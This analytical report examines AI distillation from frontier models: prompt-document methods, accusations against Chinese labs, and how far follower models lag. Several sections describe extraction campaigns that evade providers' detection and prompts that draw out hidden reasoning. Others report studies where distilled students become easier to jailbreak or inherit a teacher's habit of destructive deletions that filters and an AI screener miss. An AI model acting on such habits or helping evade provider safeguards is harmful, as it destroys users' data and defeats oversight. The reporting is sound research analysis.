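Two recent methods presented as distillation pass on a teacher's skill without training any model. In *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026), the teacher and the student attempt the same tasks. A third model compares the records of their attempts at each task and writes up to three lessons about what the student should change or keep doing. Another model merges the lessons into one document of instructions, which the student reads before each new task.

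On a spreadsheet-editing test, the open-weight student Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 28.0% of the tasks unaided and 71.7% with the document. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, solved 79.3%, so the document closed 85% of the gap. Across all model pairs, the method closed 83–89% of the gap on spreadsheets, 85–95% on household tasks in a text-based simulation, and 75–88% on chess puzzles.

The spreadsheet and household figures need some discounting because the teacher's lead came partly from written instructions, which Yuan and colleagues gave it to create a large enough gap. The analyst never saw those instructions, but an advantage that comes from written advice is the kind another document can most easily restore. The chess teachers had no such instructions, and their lead was only 15 or 16 points.

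Still, the document compared well with ordinary training. After one training pass on the same teacher records, the same student solved at most 55.5% of the spreadsheet tasks, against 75.5% with the document in that comparison. Up to four more passes brought the trained student to 72.3% at best. On the household tasks, extra training eventually overtook the document, 86.6% to 82.5%. Producing the spreadsheet document for one pair of OpenAI models cost $3.28.

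Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026), in *Artifact Distillation*, tested a similar idea and got more uneven results. The teacher, Claude Opus 4.5, solved practice problems and wrote short notes on its methods, each beginning with a line on when to use it. The student, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, first read only these opening lines and chose the notes that seemed relevant. It then read those notes in full and answered.

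| Task | Teacher's lead | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the pieces of a cut shape | 23.3 points | 52% |
| Matching columns between two tables | 29.9 points | 59% |
| Sorting words into hidden groups | 24.0 points | 0% |
| Competition mathematics | 38.6 points | 0% |

Notes helped when they applied to many problems and supplied a step the student was missing. In the table task, the correct answers had 3.2 matches per problem, and Haiku proposed 2.2 alone and 3.2 with the notes. The mathematics notes described techniques so specific that Haiku selected none in 75% of its attempts. They did little for competition problems, just as a few thousand worked solutions did little on MATH. The table notes also helped another company's model, Qwen3.5-27B, which closed about 68% of its gap to Opus.

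Neither method changes any weights, so limits on training do not apply. An inspector who audited every training run in a country would not detect either method, because the product is a text file and the extra computation happens when the student reads it. Hiding the reasoning trace would not stop D-Skill either, because Yuan and colleagues removed the teacher's reasoning before the analyst saw the records. A treaty could cover these methods only by regulating what customers do with the answers they buy.

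Training limits restrict these methods indirectly. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a document can improve a student's planning, checking and tool use, but cannot give it deeper calculation or capacity that it lacks. If a treaty kept outsiders' base models weak, such documents would help them less. D-Skill also needs a capable analyst. When the weaker student did the analysis for chess, the share of the gap closed fell from 88% to between 39% and 48%. A customer could have the shared model do the analysis unless the provider noticed and refused.

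### Whether safeguards and faults pass to the student

A country that trains on the shared model's outputs might copy its abilities but not its refusals, either by choice or by accident. In the 2023 study, student models became less toxic as they trained on more ChatGPT answers, because they learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. But their base models had little safety training that imitation could have removed.

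Distillation can make students that already refuse harmful requests less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on safe answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to make them harder to trick. Attacks succeeded against the teacher 3.1% of the time. After training, the success rate rose from 5.0% to 19.7% for Gemma-2-2B and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that even distillation on harmless tasks made students more likely to comply with harmful requests, though it also made them more useful. Both studies trained only a small set of added weights, so full training could change the size of the effect.

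The results vary by type of safeguard. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), distilled students endorsed stereotypes in 10.5% of ordinary cases, compared with 4.9% for models that had received only standard instruction training. In one privacy test, however, the students leaked information 49.7% of the time, compared with 96.5% for the instruction-trained models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that a more capable teacher doesn't reliably produce a safer student.

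Faults can pass to a student through data that looks clean. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) trained a teacher to delete files and accounts when milder actions would do. They then had it write plans for safe tasks, such as listing directories, and threw out every plan that contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "wipe". A student trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous cases, compared with 1.2% for the same model before training.

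Some of that increase came from training on short, decisive plans, which made students act quickly regardless of the teacher's habit. A control student whose teacher had learned only reversible actions still chose destruction in 6.9% of cases. In a simulation where the agents could investigate before acting, the control student returned to about the level of an untrained model, while the biased student remained 20 points above it. Dang and colleagues also had another AI model screen the training data, but it removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the habit still passed to the student.

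Three training runs that differed only in their random starting point gave very different rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The habit also passed from a Llama teacher to a Qwen student, though more weakly, and it still appeared in students with 32 billion parameters. When a prompt explicitly forbade destruction, the students nearly always complied. The researchers could not identify what in the data transmitted the habit.

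If this happened with a monopoly's model, a hidden fault could spread to every country that copied it, and inspecting the purchased answers might not reveal it. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that tests of distillation usually measure only whether the student can do the teacher's tasks. Few of them would therefore catch such a fault.

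### Small students and narrow tests

Almost all of these students are far smaller than anything a state would build to compete with a monopoly. *The Distillation Game* used a student with 3 billion parameters. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* also used small models, experimented only on mathematics, and says that real campaigns probably use models orders of magnitude larger. The largest student described here, DeepSeek's, had 70 billion parameters, and its teacher dates from early 2025.

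It is hard to judge whether these experiments overstate or understate how much ability a distiller could copy. A larger student knows more to begin with and can probably follow harder solutions, and a serious distiller would add reinforcement learning afterwards, which most of these experiments leave out. But a monopoly's lead might lie in work that takes weeks, such as designing a drug or running a research programme, and a test that a student finishes in a few minutes is weak evidence of whether that kind of ability can be copied.

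None of the experiments produced a student that matched its teacher across a broad range of tasks, as a near-equivalent model would have to. Public tests with a student close to the frontier seem rare, if any exist. The companies that could run them have commercial reasons to keep the results private.

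## Documented campaigns to train on rivals' outputs

No published test has used a student model close to the frontier, so the closest substitute is AI companies' claims about what their competitors have already done. Most of these claims come from American companies and officials who accuse Chinese developers of unauthorised distillation. The accused developers had to work around bans, whereas a country in good standing could buy a monopoly's answers openly, so these cases probably understate how easily such a country could collect them.

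Each accusation combines three claims that need different evidence: that somebody at the accused company sent the requests, that the company trained a model on the answers, and that the model improved as a result. A provider can find the requests in its own logs, but it cannot see what a competitor does with the answers, so it has to infer the training from the requests.

### Anthropic's accusations

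On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running campaigns to train on the outputs of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the developers generated over 16 million exchanges, each a prompt with its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities sought | Basis for naming the company |
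|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe wording for politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use | Metadata, shared infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

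MiniMax sent nearly four-fifths of the traffic, and Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected almost half of its requests to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A distiller would switch to learn from the strongest model available, but many ordinary customers also switch to a new model in its first days.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are few by comparison, but they contained several kinds of training material. Some prompts had Claude mark answers against a written rubric. These marks would let a developer use reinforcement learning on essays or legal arguments, which a program can't easily check. A student trained on such scores can improve without copying any of the teacher's text. Other prompts asked Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives a distiller a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace.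 Even a small collection can be useful if the base model is strong, as s1.1-32B suggests.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in naming the companies, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own platforms. It has not published its logs, so outsiders cannot check these claims. If its description is accurate, the evidence that employees of these companies used Claude is fairly strong, because it is hard to explain otherwise why the metadata leads to named researchers.

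The counts are less certain because students and programmers in China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude, also use unauthorised resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. In *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI* (2026), Thorbecke reports that Zilan Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, thinks it is probably overblown to suppose that all such accounts serve systematic distillation. Anthropic had to separate distillation from ordinary use itself, by looking for prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times in slightly different wording, all aimed at one narrow skill.

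Anthropic also has a commercial and political interest in the matter. It supports export controls on AI chips and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them because distillation at scale requires advanced chips. Training the base model does require many advanced chips, and any reinforcement learning that follows probably does too, but the distillation itself needs far fewer. Sixteen H100s could complete the example run, which used the same number of exchanges, in about 18 days.

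A larger accusation followed in June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes a letter to two senators in which Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that the campaign concentrated on reasoning by agents, software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic's spokesperson would not give details, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

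The campaign averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day over those 45 days, but only about 26 a day per account, which one busy programmer might send. A per-account limit would have to be very tight to stop a campaign like this, so a provider must instead detect that thousands of accounts are working together. Anthropic had publicly described its detection tools and countermeasures two months before the campaign began, but they did not prevent it from growing to this size.

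Much of the evidence that exposed these campaigns would be missing if the customer were a country in good standing. The country would not need false names or resellers, and its payments would be lawful. The international body could judge only by the content and volume of the questions, and the government could spread these across universities, ministries and companies that all have ordinary reasons to use the model.

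### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google both made their own disclosures on 12 February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to the US House select committee on China. Seetharaman and Arámburo, in *OpenAI says China's DeepSeek trained its AI by distilling US models*, quote its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had developed ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation.

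OpenAI's suspicions began more than a year earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of unfairly extracting results from US AI models* describes an investigation that OpenAI opened with its partner Microsoft shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. OpenAI said in the memo that distillation had continued and become more sophisticated despite its efforts to remove offenders, and that the activity came mostly from China and occasionally from Russia. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to either news agency.

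If OpenAI has seen the code, that would be better evidence of intent than a pattern in the traffic, because a tool that harvests training data was usually written for that purpose. But neither news report gives the basis for OpenAI's claim or the amount of data DeepSeek collected.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to make Google's model Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which the company normally summarises for customers. The report doesn't name the culprit. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, and Google inferred that somebody wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attempt in real time and protected the reasoning traces.

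Google attributes attempts to distill its models to private companies and researchers around the world, so some may be American or European. In 2025 it saw no direct attacks on its frontier models by state-backed hacking groups, although these groups did use Gemini for other work, including research on their targets.

The disclosures partly corroborate each other. Three companies reported unauthorised distillation within two weeks, and two of them named DeepSeek. But all three compete with Chinese developers. They have since agreed to share information about distillation that breaks their terms, according to Music Business Worldwide, so agreement among their later reports will be weaker evidence.

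### The American government's case

In April 2026 the White House science office accused mostly China-based groups of copying American models on an industrial scale, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI gave far more detail in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

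The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For each company they list the American models it used, and usually the skills it wanted. They say Alibaba wanted software engineering and customer-service dialogue, while StepFun wanted coding and agent skills for its Step 4 model. They also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5, which has become a separate dispute.

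On the role of the Chinese state, they say only that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* stresses that this wording is cautious, since a government can be aware of a campaign without directing it.

The agencies are much less cautious about the importance of distillation, which they call the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is weak evidence. On the example run's assumptions, Anthropic's 16 million exchanges would contain only about 0.4% as much text as a developer would need to train a new base model. That small share doesn't refute the agencies, because a distilled token is far more useful for training than a token of ordinary text. Settling the question would require training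 the same model with and without the American answers. Only the accused companies could do this, and they have little reason to publish the result.

The agencies rightly object that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation. A developer that trains on another model's outputs avoids an expense that the model's owner had to pay. How much DeepSeek saved this way depends on how much data it took.

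Some details in the advisory are odd. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for later updates of these models, or the agencies may have the dates wrong. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that may not have been off limits. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development, which is not distillation. None of this disproves the main accusation, but these are the parts outsiders can check, and the problems with them are a reason to be careful with the rest.

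On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China found in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Most of the documents they requested came from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the Cursor coding tool, and concerned American companies' use of Chinese models. On distillation, the committees cite federal investigations. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and attached a classified annex.

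Secret intelligence could be better evidence than a provider's logs, because an intercepted message or an informant inside a laboratory could show that a company trained on the answers. But officials may instead be repeating what Anthropic and OpenAI told them, and an outsider cannot tell which. Their statements deserve some weight, because officials may have seen more than the public has, but shouldn't count as separate proof.

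### What Chinese researchers have published

In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It concluded that distillation from American models had spread from university experiments into ordinary industrial use, with companies writing software to automate it and employing specialists to prepare the data.

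In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored this material before training smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for teams of agents working on programming problems, and used the plans to train a smaller model to organise such work.

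In these papers, the researchers themselves report training a model on the answers, a step that providers can't see. The papers are much weaker evidence of scale. The o1 collection is about 1,500 times smaller than the traffic described in Anthropic's February post, and a company that ran a covert campaign is unlikely to describe it in a journal. The papers also don't prove a breach of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and a university experiment might fall under one of them.

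A dataset can also be used after access to the model that produced it ends. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model has to answer a difficult question only once for a Chinese team to keep the useful answers and train on them. Other people can then train on them too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes foreign buyers of conversation logs from customers who used American models through legitimate accounts. A country that had lost its good standing could likewise buy answers from a country still in good standing, and the international body's records would list only the original customer.

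Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation explains Chinese models' narrowing of the gap. One American official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and both the developers and their accusers have something to gain from the answer they give.

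### Beijing's reply

China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations on 9 September, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times. A spokesperson called the American claims groundless and described distillation as an essentially neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack was a double standard, and that China would take countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The article adds that the American agencies provided no evidence. The agencies did list models and dates, but these are claims rather than records that an outsider could test.

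China's foreign ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reports.

The commerce ministry is right about the technique, and neither Anthropic nor the three agencies disputes it. They object that the companies used false accounts and trained on models whose owners had forbidden it, which the ministry has not addressed in its published remarks. In private talks in Chengdu in July, however, Chinese officials told American officials that they were open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to Reuters, but made no concrete commitment. Some Chinese developers have since asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection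 of training data begins.

In official documents, China encourages distillation as a way to bring cheaper AI into factories, but it doesn't tell companies to distil American models. A state in a monopoly arrangement could likewise say it was only promoting a standard method, unless the treaty specified whose outputs its companies could train on.

### American developers who learned from other companies' models

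The charge of a double standard has some support. Thorbecke reports that Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, told a US federal court in 2026 that distillation is "standard practice" and something AI companies generally do. His admission carries some weight because the three agencies list his company among the victims, but it is too general to show who copied whom or how much.

The Chinese commerce ministry made a similar claim in July, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models in research and training. The statement, as reported in Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, does not name the companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the South China Morning Post reported that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

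Vicuna, a 2023 model that imitated ChatGPT, is a better-documented case because its developers, mostly at American universities, disclosed what they had trained it on.

These cases differ from the ones in Anthropic's posts. Moonshot had released the weights of Kimi K2.5, so an American company could run the model on its own machines and would not need fraudulent accounts to collect its answers, though its right to train on them would depend on the licence. Vicuna's developers used conversations that ChatGPT's users had chosen to share. The American cases therefore support the ministry's claim that training on other companies' models is common, but they are poor evidence that American companies have run covert campaigns on the scale Anthropic describes.

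## How close follower models have come

By most measures, the Chinese companies that American developers accuse of distillation are still four to seven months behind the leading models. If distillation alone could copy a leading model, they should have caught up by now. The gap is fairly easy to measure, but distillation's effect on it is much harder to isolate, because the gap also reflects a company's own research, its chips and its use of published methods.

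### The lag in months

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

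Four months is a generous estimate of the lag, because Epoch could count an open model as having caught up with an older leader even if its score was slightly lower. To account for margins of error, Epoch recalculated the scores many times on random resamples of the test results, and the open model had to come out ahead in at least 5% of them. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, scored 153.5, but the margins overlap enough that K2.6 could count as its equal. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

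The real gap may be longer than six months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. The leading laboratories also don't always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference may arise because people with private benchmarks often run Chinese models on third-party servers to keep their questions secret, and those servers may run the models badly.

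The UK government's AI Security Institute measured only hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

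AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, which takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has few such simulations. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, so their real lag may be slightly shorter. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025.

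Two later figures in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are at or near the top of AISI's range. The table also includes Epoch AI's longer comparison of Chinese and American models, open or closed.

| Comparison | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Chinese and American models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
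| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | Hacking version of the ECI | 6 to 7 months |

### The Special Competitive Studies Project's report

In October 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, published *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. The report repeated the counts of exchanges that Anthropic had attributed to four Chinese companies, and warned that nobody had independently verified them. It found documented uses of the resulting models by the Chinese state for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

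SCSP estimated the best American and Chinese scores by eye from Epoch's ECI chart at six dates. The gap was about 26 points in September 2023. It fell to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and grew to about 9 by November 2025. In a later comparison, Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158.

SCSP acknowledges that "Convergence does not establish causation" and that Chinese engineers have made genuine gains. The timing is only loosely consistent with distillation as the cause. The American agencies say the campaigns began in late 2024 or earlier, so they may have had only a few months to contribute to the large narrowing of the gap before January 2025. The gap then tripled while, according to the same agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling on a large scale. Distillation may still have helped them, since the gap also depends on how fast the American companies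 were improving their models, and the Chinese models might have fallen further behind without it.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model, almost twice the size of DeepSeek-V4 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). In the results Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

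The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth, behind newer models from four American companies, as the Associated Press reported in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). A follower looks closest to the leaders when it releases a model, so a ranking from that week understates the usual gap.

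K3 was less of a break with the past than its reception suggested. The next table compares Moonshot's models with leading American models of the same period on the ECI. The K3 row uses SCSP's rounded figures and the others use Epoch's, so the K3 gap is approximate.

| Moonshot model | Released | Score | A leading American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | Grok 4, 147.4 | 6.8 |
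| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.6 | GPT-5, 150.0 | 4.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 154.2 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 157.7 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 158 | Claude Fable 5, 163 | 5 |

Moonshot gained about 17 points in a year and stayed roughly the same distance behind. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, likewise found K3's preliminary score exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, and estimated that K3 was at least four months behind the closed models and probably six. K3's progress therefore doesn't need a special explanation. But a company that distilled each new American model would also stay a steady distance behind, so the table isn't enough to tell whether Moonshot was doing this.

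### Signs that K3 learned from Claude

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House science office, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop quotes his claim that the company had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. He cited US government information that outsiders can't check.

Soon after the release, a screenshot also circulated in which K3 called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* ("White House accuses Chinese creators of the most powerful open AI model, Kimi K3") reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then analysed a larger sample of K3's answers and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of them. This is evidence that K3's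 training data contained text from Claude, but the model could also have picked up the name from the public web, which contains a lot of such text.

An August study by researchers from the University of Tübingen and other institutions offers better evidence. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model's 'reasoning' be extracted?* reports that, on certain prompts, K3's outputs were strikingly similar to the hidden reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A DeepSeek model and the American model Inkling did not resemble Claude in this way, so the similarity probably doesn't come from web data that every recent model trains on. The researchers said their work could not establish that distillation was the cause. Similar training methods might also produce similar patterns of reasoning.

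Moonshot denied the accusation and credited its own innovations, according to Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026). China's state-run Science and Technology Daily argued in a commentary, *正听* (2026), that copying could never produce such a strong model. It cited Moonshot's technical report, which describes new designs for attention, the mechanism a model uses to weigh earlier words when predicting the next one. Together these designs made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. They are good evidence of original research, because a student model can't learn a teacher's architecture from its answers. But they aren't evidence of what data Moonshot trained on, because a company can design its own model and still train it on another model's answers.

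*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that several researchers said the US claim of IP theft lacked evidence. The Algorithmic Bridge's *White House's Response to China Lacks Confidence in America* makes the strongest specific objection. It argues that K3 came out only two weeks after Fable became available, so Moonshot must have finished the main training long before.

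That largely rules out Fable as the main source of K3's ability, but Moonshot could still have added Fable's answers late in development. At the daily rate that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's campaign, two weeks would yield about 9 million exchanges, and training on them would take a large cluster days at most. Moonshot would have had to collect, clean and test everything in that time, which is possible but tight. The objection also doesn't apply to earlier Claude models, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot of collecting their answers in February.

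### What K3 could not do

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on joint tests of K3 by the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One test measured how far each model got in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, K3 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%. The American models reached the most severe level, which gives an attacker full control, on 20 flaws, and K3 did so on none. In the 32-step network attack, K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

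The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is so much weaker at hacking than on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of the skill. The two institutes had switched such filters off when they tested the American models. This explanation fits the earlier experiments, in which students learned mainly what their developers had asked the teacher about. But Moonshot may just have put less effort into hacking skills, so the result is suggestive at best.

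Z.ai's models are evidence that followers can have capabilities they can't distil. In April a White House memo said that distilled models do not match the originals but can appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer consistently true, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

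According to the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee, an American developer reported in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and given it only to selected partners, so if the report is right, Z.ai probably had little access to the answers of the model it matched. The committees conclude that China's models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch's October figure of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 is less alarming, but it averages several tests, whereas the committees' example concerns one skill.

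### Other explanations for a short lag

Chinese companies also catch up through their own research. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) attributes DeepSeek-R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning and calls Moonshot's work on large groups of cooperating agents homegrown. He concludes that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

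A follower can also reuse ideas that others have discovered. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* argues that most of the notable advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power, and that companies with less can keep up by replicating them. Replicating an idea from a published paper costs far less than the failed experiments that led to it, and doesn't require the leader's model outputs.

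Kratsios said that Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 servers, which American export rules restrict, and had reached some of them through Thailand. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, treats smuggled chips and remote use of foreign hardware as parallel ways around China's chip shortage. If K3 ran on the restricted servers, they may explain much of its strength, because thezvi attributes many of its gains to its size. That would leave less of its strength to be explained by distillation, which the American government also cites.

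Opinions differ on how much distillation has helped follower models. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, want sanctions on the companies responsible but describe the size of the transfer as "unclear and disputed". They point out that another model's answers can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training data and don't always improve the result. Klein, an Anthropic employee, told Fox News in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial" but that the company could not measure them precisely.

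Klein thinks distillation targets reinforcement learning, which gives the leaders much of their advantage. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, takes a similar view of the Chinese military papers he analysed. He told Reuters, in the article Military Times carried, that the papers describe attempts to transfer reasoning, which is expensive to develop, into smaller models. If Klein and Cheung are right, distillation closes the expensive last part of the gap. K3 fits this in one respect, since thezvi judged it closer to the leaders in its later training than in its first large run.

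Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation mainly helps at the start. Answers from a strong model quickly teach a student model the basics of reasoning, but further progress depends on the student's developer, so Chinese companies would not lose much without distillation. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* also expects losing access to it to be only a temporary setback. Independent laboratories such as Moonshot would suffer most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data.

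Both sides could be describing the same process at different times. Distilled answers might save a company months each time the leaders discover a new skill, and then matter little until the next one. If so, a cutoff would seem harmless until the leaders' next discovery, when followers would start to fall behind. Nobody has seen such a cutoff, and a complete one is becoming harder to arrange. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models now serve as teachers, so a Chinese company can distil without using an American API.

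### What changes under a monopoly

The followers in these comparisons could train models of any size their chips allowed. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10^24 to train V4-Pro. Both figures are well above MAGIC's limit. That limit would leave outsiders with old base models, so they would probably fall further behind as the monopoly advanced.

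Forethought's limit would allow both runs, and even GPT-5's, which Epoch speculatively estimates at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Today's lag is therefore a reasonable first guess at how far a country with enough chips and engineers would trail in the early years of that plan. A lead of four to seven months would be about enough for the pause of a few months that Forethought considers so valuable.

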